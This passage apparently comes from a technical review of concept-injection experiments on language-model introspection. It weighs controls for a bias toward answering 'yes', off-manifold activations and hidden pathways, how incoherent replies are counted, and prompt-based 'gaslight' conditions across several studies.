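Lindsey ran this control on Claude Opus 4.1, using unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". Injections did not increase the rate of "yes" answers. The replies became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2, which Lindsey used in the main experiment. The replies mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength increased, so the vectors were affecting the model.

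Lindsey counted answers, which can hide a change in the logits. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, points out that the same change can noticeably affect the answers to one question but not another. Adding 4 to R raises the probability of "yes" from 1.8 to 50 percent if R starts at −4, but only from 0.005 to 0.25 percent if R starts at −10, as it might on an easy control question. An experimenter who asked that control question 100 times would probably never get a "yes". Lindsey's result therefore rules out a general push toward "yes" only if the model was not much surer of its answers to the control questions than of its answer to the detection question.

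### The result in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, in *Detecting the Disturbance* (released December 2025, revised and retitled March 2026), compared the logits themselves in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They added a concept vector only to the tokens of one sentence in the prompt, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. In the control, they made the same injection but asked a different question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

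Without an injection, R was −3.96 on the detection question. Injecting at layer 0 with strength 5 raised R by 3.19, to −0.77. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" rose from 1.9 to 32 percent. Hahami and colleagues calculated a detection accuracy of 97.3 percent for this setting after adjusting for the model's initial preference for "no". Without that adjustment, the model still leaned toward "no" on average.

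The same injection raised R on the control questions by 3.22. The effect specific to the detection question is therefore 3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03, or practically zero. The other layers gave the same result. The table shows the average change in R over five strengths.

| Injection layer | Detection question | Control questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
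| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

From layer 8 onward, the average injection pushed the model slightly toward "no". Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the changes on the detection question and on the controls had a correlation of 0.999, and the difference between them averaged only −0.01. The small difference is better evidence that the model detected nothing, because the correlation would be just as high if the detection question always moved twice as far as the controls.

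### A push or a loss of confidence

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, had already found matching changes on introspection and control questions in Mistral 22B. The same happened in smaller Qwen and Llama models, some with a billion parameters or fewer.

Sridharan's results for 14 open models are less uniform. On average, an injection raised R by only 0.01 more on the detection question than on the controls, but the difference was +4.14 in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 in one with 32 billion. Sridharan found that much of the variation depended on how firmly a model answered each question without an injection. The more strongly it favoured "no", the more the injection raised R, as we would expect if injections made the model less confident.

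Sridharan reversed the questions to distinguish a loss of confidence from a direct push toward "yes". The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", and the factual questions became questions like "Is the Earth round?" A direct push would move the factual answers further toward "yes", while a loss of confidence would move them toward "no". The answers moved toward "no" in several models, including Qwen 235B and Gemma 27B, but toward "yes" in Gemma 1B. The reversed detection question gave less consistent results, and Sridharan suspects that its mention of control trials confused some models.

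Sridharan also kept the question the same and changed the vector. The model had to say whether it detected a thought about oceans. The injected concept was either oceans or something very different, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models moved significantly further toward "yes" when the concept matched. This shows that their answers did not depend on the injected concept, but a model that noticed a disturbance without recognizing its content would give the same result.

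In a comment on Sridharan's post, a co-author of *Latent Introspection* objected that, unlike in their own experiment, the vector stayed active while the models answered, which adds noise to the logits. This may explain some of Sridharan's results, but it can't explain the one in Llama 3.1 8B, where the injection also ended before the question.

### Finding the injected sentence

Experimenters can avoid the problem by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes", so that a general push toward "yes" doesn't help the model answer correctly. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama ten numbered sentences, added a concept vector to one of them, and asked which it was. They supplied the start of the reply, up to "It is located in SENTENCE", and took the number with the highest logit as the answer. For each set of sentences, they injected the vector into each of the ten in turn, so a model that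 always answered "3" would be right one time in ten.

At layer 2 and strength 5, the model chose the right sentence 88 percent of the time. The best accuracy was 76 percent at layer 3 and 65 percent at layer 4, and accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8. The 88 percent is the highest result from 77 combinations of layer and strength, but each combination had 500 predictions, so luck can't explain it.

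In another task, the researchers injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They also swapped the strengths, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. At layer 3, accuracy was 83 percent for strengths 3 and 7, and 73 percent for strengths 2 and 6. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

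#### A shortcut through attention

These tasks rule out a push toward "yes", but an injection could also push the model toward the number of the altered sentence. Hahami and colleagues measured how an injection at layer 2 changed the model's attention to each of five sentences just before it answered. In all 32 attention heads of the next layer, attention increased most for the altered sentence. That sentence has its number printed beside it, so if the model copies the number of whichever sentence draws the most attention, it will answer correctly without registering that anyone injected a thought. Moving the injection through all ten sentences does not prevent this, because the attention moves with it. The strength task has the same weakness if a stronger injection draws more attention.

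Whether this is causal bypassing depends on what the model is supposed to report. If it is reporting which sentence has unusual activations, the report depends on the state it describes, because the altered activations drew the model's attention to that sentence. If it is supposed to report an injected thought, anything else that drew its attention to a sentence might produce the same report.

An experimenter could test for the shortcut by keeping the injection and the numbered list but asking which sentence the model likes best. If the model chose the altered sentence just as often, its original answers would not show that it had looked for an injection. If it favored that sentence only when asked about injected thoughts, the question must affect how it uses the information.

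Attention may also explain why the model succeeds only with early injections. After an injection at layer 2, Hahami and colleagues converted the activations at each later layer into a provisional answer. With five sentences to choose from, these answers were right 28 percent of the time at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20. The model seems to need many layers to turn the disturbance into a sentence number, and the disturbance fades across those layers. By contrast, Opus 4.1 was best at naming injected concepts when Lindsey injected them about two thirds of the way through the model. Finding an altered sentence and detecting an injected thought may therefore be different abilities.

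#### More small models

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, July 2026) reports results on the same tasks for six models from the Llama and Gemma families. It also gives the 0.999 correlation between detection and control questions. That figure comes from the same model and 40 settings, and apparently the same data, so it is not an independent replication.

The new evidence comes from the other models. When choosing among five sentences, Llama 3B found the injected one in about 65 percent of trials at its best setting, but Llama 1B did no better than chance. On abstract concepts, the three Gemma models identified the stronger injection in about 85 to 95 percent of trials.

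Hahami, Sinha and Jain then trained Llama 1B to find the injected sentence among ten. Its average accuracy over all layers and strengths rose from 9.6 to 60.6 percent. They also report that this training made the model better at comparing injection strengths, raising accuracy from 30.2 to 52.2 percent in the best version. But guessing would score 50 percent, so even that version was barely better than chance on average. The gain in finding sentences also doesn't show that the model learned to introspect, because training could equally have taught it to copy the number of the sentence that draws the most attention.

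### Controls that resemble the detection question

Other researchers have kept the yes-or-no question and looked for better controls. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald began with 20 plain questions and ran 750 injection trials on each, in both Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Injections rarely changed a model's answer from no to yes. Each model had one clear exception. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7 percent of trials, which may be related to its habit of guessing "apple", and Llama said that snakes have eyelids in 11.2 percent. Injections also mostly favoured "no" in the models' internal scores, which supports Lindsey's finding without relying on counts of answers.

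But these plain questions lack the detection question's introduction, in which the researcher claims that they can alter the model. So Lederman and Mahowald wrote control questions with a similar introduction. In one, the researcher claimed that they could give the model the feeling of having hands. In another, the researcher said that Donald Trump would inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half the trials, and asked the model whether this was happening.

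With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it could feel hands in 29 percent of coherent replies. It said Trump was injecting thoughts into the cow in 16.3 percent, and never said so without an injection. When asked the plain question "Do you have a physical form?", Qwen said yes in only 0.4 percent of trials. Those trials covered many layers and strengths, so the comparison is rough, but the introduction seems to make a large difference.

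Qwen said yes to the real detection question more often, in roughly 30 to 60 percent of trials at similar settings. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it has some genuine access to its internal states. But the same push on all three questions could produce different rates if the model was surer of some answers than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection adds 4 to R each time:

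| Question | R before | R after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought | −4.0 | 0 | 1.8% | 50% |
| Hands | −4.9 | −0.9 | 0.7% | 29% |
| Cow | −5.6 | −1.6 | 0.4% | 17% |

All three starting probabilities are low enough to look like zero in a few dozen control trials. Lederman and Mahowald also used a sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens, which would hide such low probabilities even in a larger number of trials. Hahami and colleagues compared R on the factual questions, and the same comparison on these questions would show whether the detection question really moved further.

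#### Another model's injection

In a third control, Lederman and Mahowald showed the models a transcript in which a researcher asks another model about injected thoughts, and then asked whether that other model had received one. The transcript gives no evidence either way. With an injection in their own activations, both models still said yes about the other model. At many layers, they did so as often as when the question was about themselves. At those layers, the original reports seem to reflect an unintended push toward "yes" on questions about injections.

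With injections at some early layers, Qwen said yes much more often about itself than about another model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they put the question about Qwen into a similarly long prompt, it said yes less often. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, Qwen said yes far more often than with the long one, though in many cases still less often than about itself. They are no longer confident in their earlier interpretation.

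Lederman and Mahowald focused on results from layers and strengths where Qwen rarely claimed that the other model had received an injection, because a push toward "yes" seemed weak there. If the long prompt kept those claims rare, the push may have been stronger than it appeared.

A control question should therefore match the detection question in length, introduction and possible answers, and the model should be about equally sure of its answer to both. Any other difference could explain why the injection affects them differently. But a very close control can hide real detection. A model that detects a disturbance in its own activations might attribute it to the other model in the transcript, and subtracting the control answers would then remove some of the ability the experiment is meant to measure.

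### Evidence against a single direction

Researchers can also look for the push in the vectors themselves. If some concepts trigger detection only because their vectors point partly along a "yes" direction, that one direction should decide which concepts the model detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests this in Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues used the direction that separates the concepts Gemma usually detects (in at least 32 percent of trials) from those it usually misses, which is the difference between the two groups' average vectors. They split each concept vector into two parts:

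$$v_c = (v_c \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d} + r_c$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $r_c$ is the rest of the vector. They then swapped one part at a time between concepts from the two groups. If only $\hat{d}$ mattered, swapping the part along $\hat{d}$ would reverse the detection rates, and swapping $r_c$ would change nothing.

| Concepts | Original detection rate | After exchanging the part along $\hat{d}$ | After exchanging the rest |
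|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Usually missed | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each exchange moved the rates roughly halfway toward the other group's, so both parts matter. A single "yes" direction could still produce this result if it lay between $\hat{d}$ and some other direction, because each part of the vector would then contain some of it and exchanging either would have a partial effect. Macar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection in a regression, which makes a badly chosen direction a less likely explanation.

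Opposite vectors provide a stronger test. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected the difference between their vectors in both orders, A − B and B − A. Under a purely linear push, if one order raised R by 3, the other would lower it by 3, so at most one could trigger detection. Both orders triggered detection in 23.3 percent of 1,000 pairs of usually detected concepts and in 3.2 percent of pairs of usually missed concepts. Lindsey had similarly found that reversed concept vectors at strength 4 triggered detection in Opus 4.1 about as well as the originals.

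These results count against a direct push toward "yes", but a loss of confidence could still explain them, since opposite disturbances might both make the model less sure that the answer is no. Sridharan's reversed questions suggest that injections do weaken Gemma's confident answers. However, shrinking R toward zero can't raise the probability of "yes" above 50 percent if "yes" and "no" are the only answers. Gemma's detection rate averaged 66.1 percent for the concepts it usually detects and was 97 percent for "trees", so something besides a loss of confidence must be moving its answer toward "yes".

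Macar and colleagues also looked for features that promote "yes". They used a tool that breaks the computation in each layer into thousands of features, and selected the 200 that most favoured "yes" over "no". Switching these off made no meaningful difference to detection. Detection depended instead on the injection suppressing features that promote "no". Many of those features are active around negative answers to questions in ordinary text, so suppressing them might also make "yes" more likely on other questions.

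## Internal states the model never enters on its own

An injection can pass every check for bias toward answering "yes" and still put the model in a state that no text would have produced. If that state affects the model's report through parts of the network that ordinary text never uses, the report is poor evidence that the model can describe its ordinary states.

### Leaving the activation manifold

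Ordinary inputs produce activations that fill only a small part of the space of possible activations at a given layer. Researchers call this part the activation manifold and anything outside it off-manifold. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) mapped a small piece of the manifold in Llama 3.1 8B by asking the model questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaging the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

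The word "manifold" suggests a smooth surface, which may be an idealization. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of question in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, with a few hundred facts per task, each phrased in about 21 ways. They claim only that a simple curved shape fitted to such data is useful for steering, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

An activation can be off-manifold even if every number in it is natural. Plenty of people are 100 centimetres tall and plenty weigh 90 kilograms, but hardly anyone is both. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric version. Suppose that the natural activations for some category have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One activation lies at the right-hand edge, at $c + (r, 0)$, and another at the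 top, at $c + (0, r)$. An experimenter who combines the horizontal coordinate of one with the vertical coordinate of the other gets

$$\hat{h} = c + (r, r), \qquad \|\hat{h} - c\| = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r$$

This is 41 percent further from the centre than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any convex shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

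They also measured how far three common methods move activations in language models from their natural range. The first adds the difference between two averages, much as concept injection does. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. The third swaps values along directions found by distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that one set of points would have to travel to match another. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other in a baseline comparison. This shows that the methods move activations off the natural manifold, but it doesn't show that doing so changed any conclusions drawn from using the methods.

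### Harmless and pernicious departures

Some departures from the model's natural states make no difference because they don't change what later layers compute. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$. A later layer might also use only the sign of some value. Changing that value from 5 to 1 could then leave the output unchanged, even if it creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless but stress that this depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the final answer may still mislead a researcher studying the intermediate steps.

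A departure is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of the kind being studied. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this can happen. It takes an activation with four numbers and computes three hidden units, replacing negative results with 0:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
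u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network adds the three units and classifies the input as A if the total is above 0. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average B activation from the average A activation gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which should turn a B into an A.

| Activation | Values | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
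| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 + vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 + vector | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector turns both B activations into A's, with totals that match those of natural A activations. But B1 becomes an A entirely through $u_3$, which no natural input activates, while B2 becomes one through $u_1$, which A1 also uses. An experimenter who looked only at the totals could not tell these cases apart.

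Moving the edited B1 to the nearest point on the line between A1 and A2 removes the effect. That point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a total of 0 and is also the average of A1 and A2, so the network doesn't classify the average A activation as an A. An average of natural activations can be a state that the network never enters.

#### Dormant directions

Grant and colleagues summarize a related problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if activations do not vary along it between inputs. A swap that combines a dormant direction with one that has no effect on later layers can change the model's behavior.

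Suppose one coordinate records whether a sentence is about bread or the ocean, but nothing downstream uses it. A second coordinate is always 0, but would make the model say "bread" if it rose. A swap along a direction halfway between the two changes both, as in the gender and number example from Sutter, Yao and colleagues. Putting a bread sentence's value along this direction into an ocean sentence raises the second coordinate, and the model says "bread". The experimenter may conclude that the model uses its record of the topic, although that record has no effect.

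A dormant coordinate never varies naturally, so any change to it is off-manifold, and a careful comparison with natural activations could reveal the problem. Parasite features are harder to detect because the direction that causes the effect (singular or plural, in that example) varies in ordinary text, so the edited activation may look natural. Staying on the manifold is therefore not enough to make an intervention clean.

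#### Effects on a self-report

If an injection had no effect on later layers, the model would have no way to report it. Denying the injection would then not be a meaningful failure of introspection, just as not hearing ultrasound isn't a failure of attention.

A hidden pathway that plays no part in the model's everyday self-reports could make it say "yes" or name a concept such as bread. Repeating the trial or checking the answer would not expose the problem, because the answer would be correct and would depend on the altered activations. An unnatural state might also disrupt the model's normal self-reporting process, causing it to miss a concept it could have reported under natural conditions.

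Grant and colleagues also describe dormant behavioural changes, which appear only in some contexts. They added a third class, C, to their network, along with a number supplied by the context. The network classifies the edited B1 as an A when that number is below 0.75 and as a C when it is higher, although on natural inputs no value below 1 would produce a C. Control questions can miss changes of this kind, because an injection may leave the answer to "Can humans breathe underwater?" unchanged and still alter the answer when the prompt is about injected thoughts. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

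### Injection strength

The strength at which Lindsey injects a concept vector is a rough measure of how unnatural the injection is. The vector for "bread" is the recording for that word minus the average recording for other words, so adding it to that average at strength 1 gives back the "bread" recording, a natural activation. Strength 2 overshoots that recording by the full length of the vector, and strength 8 by seven times the length. In the experiment, Lindsey adds the vector to different tokens in a different prompt, so even strength 1 may create an unnatural combination. Opus 4.1 succeeded most often at strengths 2 and 4, which suggests that the best evidence for detection comes from states beyond the model's usual range.

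At higher strengths, the concept dominates the model's response, which Lindsey calls "brain damage". Under the "dust" vector, the model responded as if dust were in front of it: "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust". Under "poetry", it ignored the question and began, "I find poetry as a living breath". The range of strengths that works differs between concepts, and the model missed some concepts at strengths that were enough for others.

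A hidden pathway can produce a threshold, so this pattern doesn't necessarily show a threshold for noticing followed by overload. In Grant and colleagues' network, adding half the vector to B1 leaves all three units at 0. Adding the full vector raises $u_3$ to 0.5, and adding twice the vector raises $u_3$ to 2 and $u_2$ to 0.5. An experimenter who varied the strength would see no effect at first and then a growing one, mostly through $u_3$, which is silent on natural inputs.

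#### Random vectors

If the model reported any activation that was far enough from normal, random vectors should work as well as concept vectors. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 reported no random vectors until their length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported only 9 out of 100. At strength 2, it reported at least 20 percent of concept vectors. This is a minimum because the 20 percent counts only trials in which the model also named the concept correctly.

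Vectors four times as long produced fewer reports, so distance alone can't explain detection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues also ruled out vector length as the reason Gemma 3 27B detects some concepts and misses others. If random vectors mostly miss the directions a model uses, as Ferrara argues, they move the model far from its usual states with little effect, which makes them a weak test for hidden pathways. They show that a long vector isn't enough for detection, but they leave open whether concept vectors activate something that natural thoughts of bread do not.

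#### Reversed vectors

Subtracting the bread vector moves the activation away from "bread", to the opposite side of the average. No obvious concept lies there, because the vector comes from comparing "bread" with a hundred other words rather than with an opposite. Yet reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals in Lindsey's test. The words the model gave for random and reversed vectors, such as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", had no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the content, though it may still have detected the injection.

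The features promoting "no" that Macar and colleagues found in Gemma could respond to both kinds of vector. Many of them are most active when there is no injection, and become less active as injection strength increases in either direction. Ordinary text activates these features too, so they are not simply hidden pathways. The injection turns down features that the prompt would normally turn up. This doesn't establish whether anything in ordinary text turns them down by the same route, which matters more for natural introspection.

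### Which replies count

Strong injections make some replies incoherent, and studies differ in what they do with them.

| Study | Trials in the denominator | Treatment of incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | All injection trials | Count as failures |
| Macar and colleagues | All injection trials | Count as "no" |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Coherent replies, and replies that deny having thoughts or being able to introspect | Left out |

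The choice can reverse a result. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Weak injection | Strong injection |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 100 |
| Coherent replies | 95 | 40 |
| Coherent replies that claim detection | 19 | 16 |
| Detection rate among coherent replies | 20% | 40% |
| Detection rate among all trials | 19% | 16% |

By one measure, the stronger injection doubles the detection rate. By the other, it lowers it slightly.

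A researcher who leaves out incoherent replies because they don't answer the question is selecting trials by one of the injection's effects, since the injection caused the incoherence. The 40 coherent trials may involve unusual concepts, or vectors that happened to do little. The control trials go through no such selection, because nearly every reply is coherent without an injection. The strong injection's true detection rate could be anywhere from 16 percent, if all 60 missing replies would have been denials, to 76 percent, if all would have been claims of detection.

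The selection can also remove clear failures. Lindsey counts the reply about a speck of dust as a failure of introspection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the grader had a "hallucination" category for replies that mention things absent from the question. The grader could easily put a reply like the one about dust in that category, which would exclude it from the detection rate.

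Lederman and Mahowald also selected which injection strengths to include in their main results. They kept a strength only if at least 5 percent of replies were coherent at every layer and the detection rate reached 25 percent at the best layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, they tried strengths 3 to 11 and kept 7 to 10. With 821 concepts, a coherence rate of 5 percent would leave only about 41 coherent replies at a given layer and strength. The 25 percent requirement favors high detection, so the main results overstate how often Llama detects an injection across the whole range, though the paper reports the weaker strengths separately. The selection matters less for comparing detection with identification, since both rates come from the same replies.

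If incoherent replies count as "no", a model that detected the injection but could no longer write a sentence would also be counted as having missed it. A falling detection rate at high strength might therefore reflect incoherence rather than a failure to detect the injection. Macar and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using strength 2 for the version of Gemma without its refusal direction, because that version became incoherent at higher strengths.

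It would be better to report claims, denials and incoherent replies separately at each strength, and to rely mainly on strengths where coherence is close to its level in control trials. Lindsey's 20 percent figure holds up well by this standard because it includes every trial, and Opus 4.1 remained coherent on unrelated questions at the same strength.

### Keeping activations natural

#### Steering along the manifold

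An experimenter could avoid off-manifold states by following the manifold instead of a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer, such as each day of the week. They then replaced the model's activation with points along the curve between two answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, and compared the results with those from points on the straight line between them.

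When the activations for the days of the week form a loop, a straight line between two days cuts through the inside of it. If the seven days were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22 percent of the radius from the centre, far from any natural activation. Moving the activation along the curve took the model's answers through neighbouring days in order, while moving it along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The same contrast appeared for months, letters and ages.

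Oozeer and colleagues point out that the method requires labelled examples of each answer, and that the researcher must decide in advance whether the answers form a loop or an open line. They developed a version that needs only a fixed list of possible answers. It reached the intended answer on all four tasks. On the way to that answer, the model's outputs were more natural than with earlier methods for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages.

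Concept injection is a harder case because there is no obvious curve from "bread" to "secrecy", whereas weekdays have an order. Both groups also judge a path by whether the model's outputs resemble its ordinary ones, and a model ordinarily answers "no" when someone asks about injected thoughts. A method that kept the outputs ordinary would therefore tend to remove the reports the experimenter wants to study. The experimenter would have to judge naturalness by the activations, or by the model's behaviour on other tasks.

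#### Penalties on divergence

Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when searching for directions to swap. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the intended combination of values, and penalize the distance between the edited activation and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. In a simulated task, using the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Directions that caused less divergence also tended to work better on classes that the search had not used.

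The penalty requires enough labelled natural examples to average, and as A1 and A2 show, that average may be unnatural. Grant and colleagues add that reducing the divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. In their small network, a modest divergence was enough to activate one. The penalty also applies only when the intervention is found by a search, whereas a concept vector is computed by subtraction, without training.

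#### Borrowing natural activations

A simpler option is to copy an activation from a run in which the model reads or writes about bread. The model produced this activation on its own, so the experimenter can't accidentally make it far too strong. But the activation also carries other features of that run, including its grammar and tone, so copying it may be a more fat-handed intervention than adding the vector it replaces.

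The copied activation may also clash with its surroundings. Even if it is natural at its own token, the combined state can be unnatural when the neighbouring tokens come from a different text, like the mixed coordinates in the disc. Copying the activations at every token would remove the clash, but it would put the model in the state the other text produces, which amounts to changing the prompt. An injection test needs some mismatch between the text and the internal state to be informative, so no method can remove it entirely.

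### From artificial states to natural ones

Lindsey warns that concept injection puts models in a setting unlike any they meet in training or use, and that it is unclear how the results translate to more natural conditions. A model that detects an injected concept is responding to its internal state, but this is a poor guide to whether it would detect states that arise without intervention.

One reason for optimism is that whatever detects concept injection presumably does something with natural activations too. Concept injection was never part of the models' training, so, as Lindsey notes, the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. But that purpose could be narrow, such as reacting to unlikely text, and need not involve reporting on the model's own states.

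Anthropic's sports experiment, in which swapping a soccer pattern for a rugby one changed Claude's answer, comes closer to natural conditions. Claude could have chosen rugby on its own, so the new state was probably not far from one it enters naturally. However, the experiment tested only whether Claude could name what it was thinking of, not whether it could detect interference.

Researchers could test the question more directly by adapting Grant and colleagues' proposed procedure for telling harmless departures from pernicious ones. After injecting the bread vector, they would find the most similar natural activations and fit a flat surface through them. This splits the edited activation into a part on the surface and a remainder. They could run the introspection test with and without the remainder. If the model could still name bread without the remainder, that would be good evidence that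 naming works on natural states. If the model also stopped claiming to detect an injection, its earlier claims must have depended on the unnatural part of the change.

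## Detecting tampering or detecting that something is odd

Even if the injected vector doesn't favour "yes" and the state it creates is close to a natural one, a model that reports an injected thought may be responding to something other than the injection. Most of these experiments contain only normal and injected trials, with none in which the state is unusual but unaltered. A model that could detect only that its state was unusual would therefore score as well as one that could detect that someone had altered it.

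More trials of the same two kinds can't separate these explanations, even if the model scores perfectly. It also isn't obvious what a sign of tampering would be, since nothing in an activation marks it as the researcher's work. The closest thing to such a sign is a state that doesn't follow from the text. Lindsey suggests that Claude may detect something like this by checking whether its internal representations fit the rest of the context. The expected value along a direction depends on the prompt, so the real mechanism would have to be more elaborate than a single neuron, which could detect an unexpected value if the expected one were always the same.

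An experimenter can separate an unusual state from one that doesn't fit the text by making the text itself produce the unusual state.

### Pushing the model with words

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues added a condition of this kind, which they call "gaslight". They inject nothing, but open the prompt with about twenty sentences urging a concept on the model, such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "The answer to everything is sushi". They then give the usual explanation of injected thoughts and ask, "Trial 1: What do you detect?"

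On injection trials, they left out the sentences about sushi and added a concept vector over the words of that final question. They stopped steering before the reply, except in Gemma 3 27B, where steering the prompt alone had no effect. The model had to begin its reply with a number, so it couldn't work out the answer from its own earlier words.

They used 32 concepts, from "olives" to "vagueness". For each model, they searched for the layer and strength at which it detected injections most accurately, with 500 trials per combination. They then reran the best combination with 250 trials per concept, which removes most of the luck involved in selecting it. The prompt condition had 500 trials per concept.

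In the two-way version, the model could only answer that the researcher had or had not injected a thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms and a substantial detection rate. Both also reported injections when there was only the prompt. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each of three other models claimed an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Vector injected | Prompt only |
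|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

Gemma claimed an injection more than four times as often after the prompt as after a real injection. Its 10.9 percent is an average over concepts whose rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 points. Llama 8B claimed an injection almost equally often after the two manipulations, but it also raised many false alarms.

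Qwen2.5-72B never reproduced the basic effect, so its results can't show what successful detection consists of. The failure may have more to do with the prompt than with the model. *Latent Introspection* reports that the same model detected injections with only 55 percent accuracy when the prompt contained no extra document, but with 79 to 94 percent accuracy when it contained any one of five documents, including one about growing vegetables on a balcony. That experiment also injected at much later layers.

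#### Three possible answers

In the three-way version, the model could also answer that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. When the prompt gave plain instructions, Llama 70B scored near chance and chose "thought injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma failed too. Llama 8B claimed an injection in 28.9 percent of injection trials and 30.9 percent of prompt trials.

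Llama 70B's results were less uniform with a second wording, formatted as a conversation. The table shows how often the model gave each answer, as a percentage of each kind of trial.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Thought injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a vector | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Added the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

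Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model divided the injection trials almost evenly between the two kinds of manipulation. Yet it reported an injection more than twice as often after a vector as after the prompt, mostly because it detected vectors more often. It reported some manipulation in 78 percent of injection trials and 45 percent of prompt trials. Of those reports, 52 percent in injection trials and 38 percent in prompt trials named an injection as the cause, so if the model can identify the source at all, it does so poorly.

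### What the confusion means

The prompt condition can itself encourage the model to claim an injection. The added text tells the model to mention sushi in every response, and the experimenter asks for a concept only if the model claims to have detected one. In the two-way version, a model could therefore claim an injection to follow the instruction, without sensing anything odd about its state, so its false reports are not clear evidence of a general sensitivity to oddness.

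The three-way version has a different weakness. Anyone who reads twenty sentences about sushi can tell that the researcher has manipulated the prompt. A model that could only read and notice oddness could pass by answering "prompt manipulation" whenever it saw such sentences and "thought injection" whenever something seemed odd without them. Llama 70B answered "nothing" in 55 percent of the prompt trials, which looks more like a failure to use the text than a failure of introspection.

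A better design would put the sentences about sushi in every trial, inject a different concept in half of them, and ask only about the injection. The text would then not help the model answer, and the model's state would be odd in every trial.

The injection layer also matters. Every model's best results came from injections between layers 2 and 8, and Llama 70B's came from layer 2 of 80. When a vector is added that early, nearly every layer processes it much as it would process a change of wording. A model may therefore confuse an injection with a change of wording more easily there than at the much later layer that worked best in Lindsey's experiment.

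#### Mistakes about the source

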